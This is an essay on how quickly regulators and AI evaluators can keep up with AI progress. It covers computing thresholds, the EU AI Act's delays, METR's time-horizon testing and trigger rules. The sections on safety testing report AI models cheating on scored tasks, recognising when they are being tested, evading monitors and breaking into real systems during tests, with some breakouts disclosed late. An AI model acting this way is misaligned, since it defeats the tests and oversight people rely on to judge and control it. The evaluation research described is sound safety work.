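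Illinois's audits will start later still, in 2028. Auditors need agreed methods for judging advanced AI and staff who understand it, and few organisations have either. The EU allowed more time than Illinois for its high-risk duties and still had to postpone them, so 2028 may also be too early. If the audits start on time, auditors will examine models about four doublings beyond those that legislators knew when they passed the law.

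### How a computing threshold goes out of date

Many AI rules apply only to models that took a lot of computation to train. In December 2023, EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or ten trillion trillion. The AI Act presumes that a model above this threshold could pose risks to society as a whole, and requires its developer to assess those risks, test the model and report serious incidents. When negotiators agreed on the threshold, it covered only a handful of models, including GPT-4. California and New York chose a threshold ten times as high, 10²⁶ operations.

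A fixed threshold goes out of date in two opposite ways. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so dangerous models can fall below it. Meanwhile the largest training runs keep growing, so the threshold also catches more and more models that are far behind the best ones. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and the largest training runs grow fourfold, the right threshold after t years would be

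10²⁵ / 3ᵗ to keep covering the same capability, but

10²⁵ × 4ᵗ to keep covering only the most advanced models.

The table shows how far the two had moved apart by each stage of the Act.

| Date | Threshold needed to cover the same capability | Threshold needed to cover only the most advanced models |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023, agreement | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| August 2024, entry into force | half of that | 2.5 times that |
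| August 2025, duties begin | a sixth | 10 times |
| August 2026, enforcement begins | an eighteenth | 39 times |

By the time the Commission could enforce the rules, the two thresholds differed about 700-fold. A single threshold can't track both a fixed level of capability and the leading companies, so lawmakers have to choose which to regulate. Regulating the leaders makes sense if the main danger is from abilities nobody has seen before. If the danger is that a model can help someone make a weapon, a fixed level of capability is the better target, because the model doesn't become safer when better ones exist.

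The AI Act's threshold also excludes the computation customers use when they run a model. It covers the computation developers use to improve a model before release, including reinforcement learning and the production of training data. Bengio and colleagues report that reasoning models gain most from computation during use on complex problems in mathematics, software and science. OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model, in September 2024, six weeks after the Act entered into force.

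Suppose that using 100 times as much computation per answer improves results on some task as much as using ten times as much in training. A company could then train a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the threshold, and have it use 100 times as much computation per answer. It would perform that task as well as a quicker model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, five times the threshold. The Act would presume that only the second model is risky. The first would be more expensive to use, which would limit how many people could use it this way until computation became cheaper. The 100-to-ten ratio is invented, and the real ratio differs between tasks.

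The threshold is less out of date than this suggests. The leading companies train their models with far more than 10²⁵ operations, so the EU's rules still cover them however long their models compute. The threshold can miss smaller models from companies that follow the leaders, but the Commission can designate a model below it as risky. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. Parliament and the member states then have three months to object to a change, which they can extend to six, so this last step alone can take one and a half doublings.

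Computation also has the practical advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas capabilities become clear only through testing. A threshold based on test results would track danger more closely, but regulators would need tests that stay informative as models improve.

### Slow to notice or slow to act?

A regulator may act late because it was slow to notice a change or slow to respond to it. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, separates these two delays. Observational lag is the time until a change and its effects become reliably visible. Institutional lag is the time from a confirmed signal to a substantive response, such as a binding duty, a formal investigation or money that reaches people. Consultations and public statements don't count. Liu writes about robots and other machines that act in the physical world, but the distinction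 applies to AI in general.

Regulators can take much longer to recognise a danger than to act on it. After a Boeing 737 Max crashed in October 2018, American regulators let the others keep flying for more than four months. They grounded the whole fleet three days after a second one crashed on 10 March 2019.

Outsiders cannot easily see research inside AI companies. The public learned of Anthropic's speed-up from METR about 13 months after it began, a delay of more than three doublings. A law that took effect immediately would not have shortened that delay. New York's requirement to report safety incidents within 72 hours will help regulators notice accidents sooner, but a model can become much more capable without causing one.

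The EU had the opposite problem with high-risk uses such as hiring. It identified them in 2021 but won't regulate them fully until the end of 2027. Better monitoring would not have made the rules take effect sooner.

Liu adds that a regulator can react quickly to everything it sees and still be far behind, because it sees only a small share of what companies do. An average response time would not show this, because it leaves out every case the regulator missed.

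### Safeguards, missing staff and politics

The EU's high-risk duties for uses such as hiring will begin 79 months after the Commission's proposal. Lawmaking took 39 months, the planned transition was 24, and the postponement added 16. Even on the original schedule, the duties would have taken more than five years to begin. So most of the delay came from how the EU makes laws, and at most a fifth came from missing the schedule. But the 16-month postponement contains about a quarter of the doublings in AI capability over the whole period, because AI was improving faster by then.

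Much of the time spent on lawmaking was deliberate. The elected Parliament and the governments of 27 countries both had to agree, and each could correct the other. The transition period was also deliberate, since companies need time to change their products and regulators need time to hire. Even before proposing the postponement, the European Commission held a public consultation, asked for evidence, invited companies to describe their experiences and set up a panel of small businesses. These steps take months, but they give officials information they don't have.

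The European Union gives two main reasons for the postponement in the amending law: the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in 2023 and expected them by April 2025. Writing them was difficult partly because experts had to agree on how to measure qualities such as an AI system's robustness, and there were few established methods for doing so. More staff would have helped set up the authorities sooner, but might not have settled how to measure those qualities.

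The amending law also urges the Commission to give its AI Office, which supervises the most powerful models, enough permanent staff with technical expertise. When national authorities ask the AI Office to act against an AI system it supervises, the office has up to four months to tell them whether it will, so AI capability can double before an investigation has to start.

Politics also contributed to the delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the EU to pause the Act for two years. The late standards were a good reason to postpone, but some who wanted a postponement also disliked the rules. Their influence is hard to separate from the practical problems, so the 16 months are only an upper limit on the delay that better preparation would have prevented.

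### When authorities act within days

Some authorities have responded to AI, or to other urgent dangers, far faster than AI can double.

| Event | Response | Days | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT exposes some users' data, 20 March 2023 | Italy's data-protection authority orders OpenAI to stop using Italians' data | 10 | EU privacy law of 2016 |
| Automated calls imitate President Biden's voice, 21 January 2024 | The US communications regulator announces that AI voices in such calls are illegal without consent | 18 | US telephone law of 1991 |
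| Users spread sexualised images made with Grok, from late December 2025 | Indonesia blocks Grok on 10 January 2026 | about 14 | Existing rules for online platforms |

None of these authorities needed a new law. The harm was visible, and they could reverse any decision that turned out to be wrong. ChatGPT was available in Italy again after four weeks, once OpenAI had explained more clearly how it used data and added an age check. But the full investigation into whether OpenAI had broken the law took 21 months. It ended in December 2024 with a €15 million fine, which OpenAI challenged in court.

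The American case shows why broad wording lasts longer than technical detail. In 1991 Congress restricted calls that used an "artificial or prerecorded voice". Congress had recordings and simple machines in mind, but the words also cover an AI that imitates a president's voice. If the law had listed the devices of the time, the regulator would have had to wait for a new one. *Principles-Based Regulation and Emerging Technology* (Marchant and Carter, 2011) explores this kind of approach for new technologies.

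Companies can't be sure what a broad principle requires until a regulator or court applies it. A rule that developers must take "reasonable care" would still make sense after ten doublings, but two companies could interpret it very differently, and a court might not settle its meaning until years later. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations is clear from the start but becomes less useful each year. Lawmakers can combine the two by putting a lasting principle in the law and technical details in guidance that regulators update.

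Legislatures can also act quickly in a crisis. In March 2020 the US Congress passed its main pandemic relief law two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. The law's flat $600 a week for the unemployed was crude, but it got money to them. Quick laws are often imprecise, which matters less if they expire after a few months, as the $600 payments did.

### The case for slow laws

Laws that come too early can last a long time. In 1865 the British Parliament, worried about heavy steam engines, required someone to walk in front of every self-propelled vehicle on the road. It didn't exempt light motor cars until 1896. Anyone who wanted to change the rule had to persuade Parliament that cars were safe, but hardly anyone could drive one at a useful speed while the rule applied.

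Courts can also strike down laws that go further than a constitution allows. Maryland, Montana and New York were among the first American states to pass compensation laws for injured workers, and courts overturned all three early laws. New York had to amend its constitution before it could try again. A slower start might have saved it some of that trouble, though other states also learned from the early attempts what to avoid.

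California may have benefited from waiting. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take steps to prevent disasters. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, though smaller ones could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires less and drew less industry opposition. Supporters of the earlier bill would say that California lost a year, during which AI's time horizon doubled about three times, and got a weaker law. Whether the delay was worth it depends on whether SB 1047 would have prevented serious harm, which nobody can now establish.

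Rules must also stay the same long enough for people to follow them. If a company needs six months to comply and the government rewrites the rule every four months to keep up with AI, the company will never comply with the current version. Many laws don't need to change that often. Refusing to hire someone because of their race is illegal in the EU and the US whether a manager or an AI makes the decision, and that ban doesn't need updating as AI becomes more capable.

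The argument for waiting holds only if a government can repair the damage once it knows more. It can order compensation years later for someone a hiring system unfairly rejected, but it can't recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Two years of careful consultation about such models could therefore do much more harm than a flawed rule that lawmakers later have to correct.

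## Can safety testing finish before the next model arrives?

A developer can withhold a dangerous model only if it recognises the danger before release, and it may not have much time to do so. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, which fits between those releases. But fully assessing the risks can take months, and so can building a test hard enough for the next model.

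### Which steps can go faster?

An evaluator first builds tasks and measures their difficulty by having people attempt them. The model then attempts the tasks, reviewers check whether it cheated, and someone decides what the results mean for safety.

| Step | Time needed | What money or automation can speed up | What stays slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building tasks | Months for a large set | More authors can work at once | Finding mistakes in very hard tasks |
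| Timing people | At least as long as the longest task | More people can work at once | One attempt at a month-long task takes a month |
| Running the model | About a day in theory | Nearly everything | Getting access and repairing broken tasks |
| Checking for cheating | Days | AI can flag suspicious runs | People must settle unclear cases |
| Judging the risk | Weeks or months | Reading and sorting evidence | Questioning the company and weighing conflicting evidence |

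The first two steps can take most of a year. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called for longer tasks early in the year, but METR did not publish results on them until November. That is long enough for AI's time horizon to double about twice.

METR first tries the model on a small practice set to find the software that suits it best, then starts about 1,000 runs on the real tasks. These would finish in a day if nothing went wrong, but METR often has to restart them because its systems break or a task needs fixing. Longer tasks would add little time, because an AI that works five times as fast as a person, day and night, would finish four months of human work in just over five days.

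Cheating is harder to deal with because a program scores the results, and a model may satisfy the program without doing the task. METR searches for cheating with language models and keywords, and several people then review the suspicious runs. METR can count a run in which the model cheated as a success, count it as a failure or leave it out. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on this choice. The highest figure is more than four doublings above the lowest, so the choice changed the estimate by more than a year of progress would.

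A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. METR's *Notes* describe an experiment from November 2026 in which AI investigators explored 19 tests of a model's intentions and 36 tests of its abilities. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. More realistic tests might help, but they take longer to build, and METR doubts whether it can make them realistic enough.

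Tests of dangerous abilities have also become dangerous themselves. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' systems during tests. METR has built a monitor that can block an agent's actions before it takes them, but this adds one more thing to check before a test can start.

The final judgement relies on more than test scores. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists real-world effects, extrapolation and information from the company as further evidence. OpenAI answered a checklist about whether anything could have made GPT-5's results misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). A language model can't make a company answer questions sooner or more fully, even though it can read thousands of pages overnight.

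Mother Jones reports that METR's assessment of AI's role in Anthropic's research took four people 11 weeks. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon would become 1.6 times as long in that period.

### How tests wear out

For years, developers compared language models on MMLU, a quiz covering subjects from history to genetics. According to Lee, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024, leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. They can't score much higher without cheating, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

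FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, stopped being useful much faster. When the test launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%, and Epoch declared the test saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from slightly different sets, because Epoch corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems in June 2026, about three months before it declared Tier 4 saturated.

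METR's time horizon has no maximum score, but it becomes less reliable when models fail too few of the tasks. METR needs those failures to find the limit of a model's abilities, and only 5 of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 set took people 16 hours or more. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the difference between 8 and 20 hours is almost five months of progress.

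Adding longer tasks keeps a test useful for longer, but the extra time shrinks as AI progress speeds up. The longest tasks in METR's test set took people about 30 hours. Extending that to 160 hours, or one working month, would leave room for 2.4 more doublings in the length of task AI can complete. Those doublings would take 17 months at the old pace of one every seven months, but less than nine months at one every 3.6 months.

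Marcus thinks the worry about saturation is overdone, because METR's tasks run out only if a 50% success rate is enough, and models still have plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95%. He is right about whether an employer can rely on a model, but an attacker can try repeatedly. A model with a 10% chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt has an 88% chance of getting in at least once in 20 attempts. Safety testers therefore need tasks on which models rarely succeed, and those are the first to run out.

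Replacing an outdated test also makes it harder to measure trends. METR left more than half of the earlier models out of its January 2026 revision, partly because some were no longer available and others needed major changes to the software that connects them to the tasks. If evaluators have to replace their tests every year, they may never have a long series of results from any one test.

### What METR's new tasks can measure

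METR's longer tasks from November 2026 let it measure whether AI can complete longer jobs. Kinniment and colleagues also used tasks that require judgement and that people have to score.

Human scoring catches problems that a program misses. In an earlier METR study, the people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed automatic tests. But an expert has to read each answer. If marking an answer takes an hour and METR gives each new model six attempts at each of 50 tasks, every model needs 300 hours of expert work, which is almost two months for one person. Several people could share the work, but they may disagree about what a good answer is.

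Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests but thought a fuller understanding would need much more work. The new tasks still can't be used to calculate a doubling time for judgement or to show how a model would behave if it believed nobody was testing it.

### Timing a month of work takes a month

Suppose METR wants to measure a horizon of one working month. It needs tasks well beyond that length, say four months, on which METR's usual curve predicts the model would succeed about 23% of the time. A person working full-time would need four months to attempt one such task, which is longer than a doubling time of 3.6 months. By the time they finished, the one-month horizon would have grown to 2.2 months, and the task would be less than twice as long as the horizon.

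Finding programmers to attempt the tasks would be harder than paying them. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, 640 hours cost $32,000, so three attempts at each of 20 tasks would cost about $1.9 million, which a large AI company could easily pay. But the tests would also need 60 experienced programmers who can leave their jobs for four months. Witkin already criticises METR for relying on a small and biased sample of people from its own circles, and longer tasks would narrow the choice further.

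Some of these people would also fail or give up. METR usually averages only the successful attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are if the slowest people never finish. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, models' horizons rose by between 28% and 47%.

Starting with even longer tasks doesn't necessarily help, because they take even longer to time. Let h be the horizon when timing begins, in months of human work, and T the doubling time. A task of length L will be four times as long as the horizon when people finish it only if

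L = 4h × 2^(L/T)

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, this equation has no solution once h is above about 76 hours, or just under half a working month. Above that limit, by the time a person finishes any task, the horizon has grown past a quarter of the task's length. Claude Mythos Preview would already be over the limit if its horizon is 87 hours, as the rough conversion suggests, but METR could not confirm that figure. If tasks only had to be twice as long as the horizon, the limit would double, but AI would reach it only 3.6 months later.

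Evaluators can avoid the delay by asking experts to estimate how long a task would take, as METR already does for some tasks. But nobody can check such estimates for work that no one has completed, and experts may misjudge long projects more than short ones. Evaluators can also infer a task's difficulty from which models can solve it, as Nguyen and Fithian do in part. This could show which of two models is better without timing anyone, but it wouldn't show how many hours of human work either can do.

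A safety test may not need those hours. An evaluator can build a well-defended network and let a model try to break into it. The result comes quickly, but if the model fails, the test gives little indication of how soon a later model will succeed.

### How early must a developer act?

A developer that tests its models every six months may pass one model and then build a dangerous one before the next test. Six months was a realistic interval until recently. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a new assessment after six months of accumulated improvements or a fourfold increase in effective compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows 11-fold a year, and at that rate a fourfold increase takes about seven months.

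To be safe, the developer has to act at a fraction of the dangerous level. If I is the number of months between tests, R the number of months needed to put safeguards in place, and T the doubling time, this fraction is

2^(−(I + R)/T)

The table shows the horizon at which the developer would have to act, assuming that a model becomes dangerous at a horizon of 100 hours.

| Tests and safeguards | Doubling time of 7 months | Doubling time of 3.6 months |
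|---|---|---|
| Tests every six months, safeguards ready immediately | 55 hours | 32 hours |
| Tests every six months, safeguards ready in three months | 41 hours | 18 hours |
| Monthly tests, safeguards ready in three months | 67 hours | 46 hours |
| Constant tests, safeguards ready in three months | 74 hours | 56 hours |

With the shorter doubling time, monthly tests let the developer wait until 46 hours instead of 18. Constant testing adds only ten more hours, because most of the remaining delay comes from preparing the safeguards. Once tests are monthly, the developer gains more by preparing safeguards in advance than by testing more often.

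Measurement errors require a larger margin. If the true horizon could be twice the measured one, developers have to halve every figure in the table. The developer in the second row would then have to act at a measured nine hours when the doubling time is 3.6 months. If the measurement was right, the developer would have acted more than a year early, perhaps delaying useful products for no benefit. Even this margin is too small if capability jumps. The same conversion for Mythos Preview implied almost three doublings within two months, enough to go from 13 hours to 100.

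Anthropic's threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research illustrates the risk of having no margin. Rodriguez explains that by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to have made its AI much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August 2026, Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold. By early November, METR's estimate of the pace of AI progress roughly matched the pace the threshold describes. If Anthropic crossed it, outsiders found out afterwards, and any safeguards it began installing in response would have been late.

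### From "High" to "Critical" in seven months

Cyber security provides the clearest example of a developer passing from one danger level to the next. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, rates a model "High" if, for example, it could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A "Critical" model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

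In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cyber security (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI, 2026). About seven months later, on 1 September, the company named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical one (*Path to Astra*, OpenAI, 2026). That is nearly two doublings at 3.6 months each. A government that began a nine-month response at the first announcement would have finished two months after the second.

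Forecasts based on the older trend would have left too little time for safety testing. In late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling about every eight months. By early 2026 it had shortened its estimate to under five months, and newer models then exceeded that trend too. Over seven months, task length grows 1.8-fold if it doubles every eight months and 2.6-fold if it doubles every five.

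OpenAI acted before it had proof in both cases. As a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, and on 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, 25 days before confirming that it was. This saves time because evaluators only have to show that a model might be dangerous, which is much easier than measuring how dangerous it is. But precautions can keep useful tools from the people who defend computer systems, and a company under pressure to release may not keep setting itself such strict rules.

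A test just before release is also too late for a model at the Critical level. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for High models, and during development as well for Critical ones. Otherwise, a company might have an unprotected Critical model on its own computers for weeks before anyone tests it.

### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who work inside a company can see a model long before the public does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting such evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers.

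This could save weeks of negotiation and technical preparation for every new model. The evaluators can also notice changes that no test measures, such as researchers giving AI larger projects, and can ask about a strange result while the people who produced it still remember what it means. An outside team that visits once a year must relearn much of this each time.

However, the arrangement makes people slower to replace. METR has about 30 staff, according to The Indian Express, so six people are about a fifth of the organisation. Giving four companies the same attention would take 24 people. METR is hiring heavily, but it needs people with skills that AI companies pay very well for, and new staff need time before they can judge a confidential research programme.

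The evaluators also depend on the company's permission. Mother Jones notes that they have far less independence than the law gives bank examiners. After the autumn assessment, METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed important evidence, but could not let them check it. Embedded evaluators can therefore help someone outside the company's management learn of a danger sooner, but this doesn't necessarily let anyone act on it sooner unless the evaluators are also allowed to warn the authorities.

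### Testing during training

Developers save copies of a model at intervals while they train it, and they can test each copy. They could run a short automatic test every few days and a thorough one whenever the score passes a set level. They would then find out about a dangerous skill weeks before the model was finished, and could prepare safeguards or stop training.

A half-trained model often performs worse than the finished one, because later stages of training teach it to follow instructions and use tools. Evaluators can estimate the difference from earlier models, but a new training method may change it. Developers must also avoid using the alarm's score to guide training. Otherwise the model may do well on the test without being any safer, and they will no longer learn much from the test.

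Testing also has to continue after training, because the same model may be able to do more once someone gives it better software or more computation per answer. METR checks that its own runs have enough computation, but a criminal with more money could exceed whatever limit the evaluator chose.

OpenAI's measurements of how often its agents complete real research tasks are another form of continuous testing. This kind of test stays useful longer because the work gets harder as the agents improve, but that also makes the trend harder to interpret. OpenAI wants AI companies to be required to publish such measurements, which would let outsiders see a change between releases.

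Public summaries of the evidence have also started to appear more often. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they were publishing an update only nine months after the first *International AI Safety Report*. In those months, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%.

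### Forecasting the danger and letting AI do the testing

A forecast can give developers time to prepare for a dangerous skill before any model has it. If a model's measured horizon is one eighth of the dangerous level, three doublings remain. Those would take about nine months at METR's doubling-time estimate of 89 days, or 13 months at its estimate of 131 days. If the measured horizon could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the remaining time ranges from about six to 17 months.

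That forecast is too vague to set a release date, but it is enough to decide when to start work. A developer that needs six months to protect a model from theft should begin now. Forecasts can also reduce the number of full assessments. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 also considered near-future models, so a slightly better model would not automatically need a new full assessment, though a sudden jump in capability would still require one.

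AI can speed up several of the steps. METR used an AI reviewer to read GPT-5's reasoning. The reviewer found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. AI reviewers can read every run, whereas people have time for only a sample. They also improve automatically as AI improves, unlike any other part of the process.

But the newest model most needs checking, and evaluators may have only weaker models to check it with. In another METR experiment, an AI agent worked on a hidden second task while an AI monitor looked for signs of it. The monitor's accuracy depended on how capable it was relative to the agent. A separate METR study found that small models could learn to evade larger monitors, so even a stronger reviewer may miss problems. Using a copy of the new model as the reviewer would remove the difference in ability, but the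 copy might overlook the same problems or, if the model is trying to deceive people, help to hide them.

Evaluators can test an AI reviewer by planting cheating in some runs and counting how many cases it finds. If it finds 95 of 100, they have some reason to trust it with similar cases. For now, AI can take over much of the reading and scoring, but people still have to work out what to look for, including new kinds of cheating to plant for the next model. METR's staff found AI-designed tests of little use.

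## What would institutions have to change to keep up?

An early warning about AI helps a government only if the government can act in time. Suppose office workers start losing their jobs to AI and the government wants to support them. It has to notice the losses, decide what to do, set up the support and get money to people. The table shows how it might cut the response from 30 months to six. The durations are invented, but they resemble delays that governments have had.

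| Part of the response | Before | After | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 9 months | 2 months | Monthly payroll data replace a yearly survey |
| Decision | 12 months | 1 month | Lawmakers agree in advance when support will start |
| Implementation | 6 months | 2 months | Staff, software and contracts are ready |
| Effect | 3 months | 1 month | Flat payments replace individual calculations |
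| Total | 30 months | 6 months | |
| Doublings at 7 months each | 4.3 | 0.9 | |
| Doublings at 3.6 months each | 8.3 | 1.7 | |

Agreeing in advance saves 11 of the 24 months, or about three doublings at 3.6 months each. Faster detection saves about two doublings, faster implementation one, and a faster effect half of one. No single change is enough. A government that decided instantly but changed nothing else would still take 18 months, or five doublings, to respond.

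Responding faster also lets a government wait for better evidence. Suppose AI will put many office workers out of work once its time horizon reaches 160 hours, or one working month. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a government that needs 30 months to respond would have to start when the horizon is half an hour, and few voters would agree to pay for a new support programme on that evidence. A government that needs six months could wait until the horizon is 50 hours.

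### Noticing a change within months

Governments already collect much of the labour data they need. Since 2013 British employers have had to tell the tax authority what they pay each employee, on or before payday. The national statistics office uses these reports to publish a first estimate of the number of employees within about three weeks of the end of each month. The reports don't include occupations, but an American version that did could show almost immediately whether hiring was falling in the jobs most exposed to AI. Employers would have more paperwork, and the first estimates would often need correcting.

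Governments know much less about what happens inside AI companies. A law could require large developers to report every quarter how their newest internal models score on a fixed set of tests, how much computing power they use for experiments and AI agents, and how much research AI completes without help. American banks already file detailed accounts with their regulators about 30 days after each quarter ends. On that schedule, a regulator would have data on any change within four months, whereas the public learned of Anthropic's speed-up after 13 months. The regulator might still need two or three reports to tell a lasting change from one unusually good model. It would also need excellent security, because the reports would be valuable to rival companies and foreign spies.

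A law that requires companies to report AI incidents would also have to require them to monitor their agents, because they can report only what they have noticed. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for the AI Act, said in November that companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires, but that they sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In the US, AI companies often disclosed breakouts by their agents weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them (CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*).

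Governments also need staff who can understand the reports. The two units of the EU's AI Office that supervise AI companies employ 71 people and expect about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. At an assumed €150,000 each, they would cost €24 million a year, which is little for the EU. Hiring them is harder because AI companies pay far more, though the UK AI Security Institute has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The EU can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency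 requirements* (2026)).

In *We need a Department of AI* (2026), Orynbayev, a former deputy prime minister of Kazakhstan, argues that the US needs a government department for AI. Orynbayev thinks civil servants who stay close to AI companies could draft rules faster. That may be true, but in most cases so far, negotiating the rules has taken much longer than drafting them.

### Deciding before the emergency

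A trigger rule is a measure agreed in advance that takes effect when an indicator crosses a set value. Governments have used such rules for decades to support people in recessions. Economists call unemployment benefits an automatic stabiliser because spending on them rises when more people lose their jobs, without any new decision. Some stabilisers have explicit triggers. Under a 1970 US law, people who have used up their normal benefits can get up to 13 more weeks if unemployment in their state is high and has risen enough compared with the two previous years.

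In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the US government automatically send people money once the three-month average of the unemployment rate was at least half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous 12 months. The first year's payments would total 0.7% of US output, or about $210 billion today.

In the earlier example, AI eliminates ten million extra jobs. If displaced workers' chances of finding a job stayed the same and the losses took two years, the unemployment figures for the fourth month would set off Sahm's trigger. If the losses took ten years, they would never set it off, because unemployment would rise by less than 0.4 points in any 12 months. That is reasonable for emergency payments, since slow job losses do less damage. But a gradual fall in the hiring of young people would need a different trigger.

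RAND recommends emergency spending that starts when the number of displaced workers crosses a threshold. The spending should not depend on proof that AI displaced them, which could take years to find. Sahm's trigger avoids this delay because it is based on a rise in the unemployment rate, whatever the cause.

Trigger rules for AI models are less developed. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes "if-then" rules for public bodies, under which a certain capability or pattern of incidents would automatically trigger tighter access, an independent review or a suspension. Xavier has not tested the idea. It also needs an indicator as regular and widely accepted as the unemployment rate, and no measure of dangerous AI capabilities is close to that yet.

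When lawmakers can't define a precise trigger for intervention, they can still give officials the power to act in advance and let them judge when to use it. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU used existing powers to open a formal investigation over the Grok images in January 2026, 11 months before its new ban applied. The drawback of broad powers is that companies can't know exactly when officials will use them.

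### Rules, contracts and staff in reserve

A legislature can also pass a short law and leave the details to an agency or minister who can change them quickly. On 13 March 2020 the German parliament took one day to pass a law that let the government ease the conditions for short-time pay by decree. Short-time pay replaces part of people's wages when their employers cut their hours. By April, about six million people were receiving it. The employment agency already had procedures and software because it had paid the benefit for decades. Short-time pay is better suited to a temporary slump than to job losses from AI, because it keeps people in jobs that AI may soon eliminate. But a government could prepare a different benefit in the same way.

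The German government's power to issue these decrees expired at the end of 2021. The EU set a much weaker limit for its AI rules. Under *Article 97*, the European Commission can change technical details such as the computing threshold for five years from August 2024, and this power renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the member states object. The Commission doesn't have to report on its use of the power until November 2028, by which time AI's time horizon could have doubled about 13 times. Xavier suggests that public bodies review their AI rules every three or six months.

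Strict expiry dates can also remove a useful law when people need it most. A 2015 US law protects companies that share information about cyberattacks with each other and the government. It lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 because Congress hadn't renewed it. In November 2026, as concern grew about attacks by AI agents, it was again due to expire within weeks, CNA reported.

Agencies can save more time by signing contracts before they need them. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress required the Federal Emergency Management Agency to do this for disaster supplies. An employment ministry could sign similar contracts for call centres, computing and temporary staff, paying a fee even in years when it didn't use them. If the fee was $50 million a year and an emergency came once in ten years, the government would pay $500 million to save perhaps four months. Without the contracts, a million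 unemployed people would be left waiting for about $8 billion in benefits over those four months.

AI could speed up officials' work. In 2025 the British government tested an AI tool on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and reported that the tool found nearly the same themes as officials. Such tools reduce the time officials spend reading responses, but citizens still need time to write them and politicians still need time to negotiate.

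Letting computers make decisions is riskier. Between 2013 and 2015, an automated system in Michigan wrongly accused about 40,000 people of cheating on unemployment benefits. The state reviewed about 22,000 cases that the system had decided alone and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. Modern AI may make fewer mistakes, but it can still repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices.

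Governments that use AI also come to depend on the companies they supervise. In May 2026, the US Department of War announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks (White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026)). An agency that relies on one company's model for its daily work may hesitate to order the company to withdraw that model.

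### Measures that work at once

Some measures take effect much faster than others. A payment helps on the day it arrives. An order to stop offering a model works within hours if the company runs the model on its own computers, though it also cuts off people who use the model harmlessly. Retraining, new power lines and university courses take years, however quickly a government decides on them.

Governments can support people with weekly payments while they retrain, since payments help sooner than new skills do. Paying someone $480 a week during a two-year course costs about $50,000, five times the $10,000 assumed earlier for the course itself. For a million people, the payments would cost $50 billion. If AI made the new skills worthless before the course ended, the payments would still have been useful, but the money spent on teaching would be lost.

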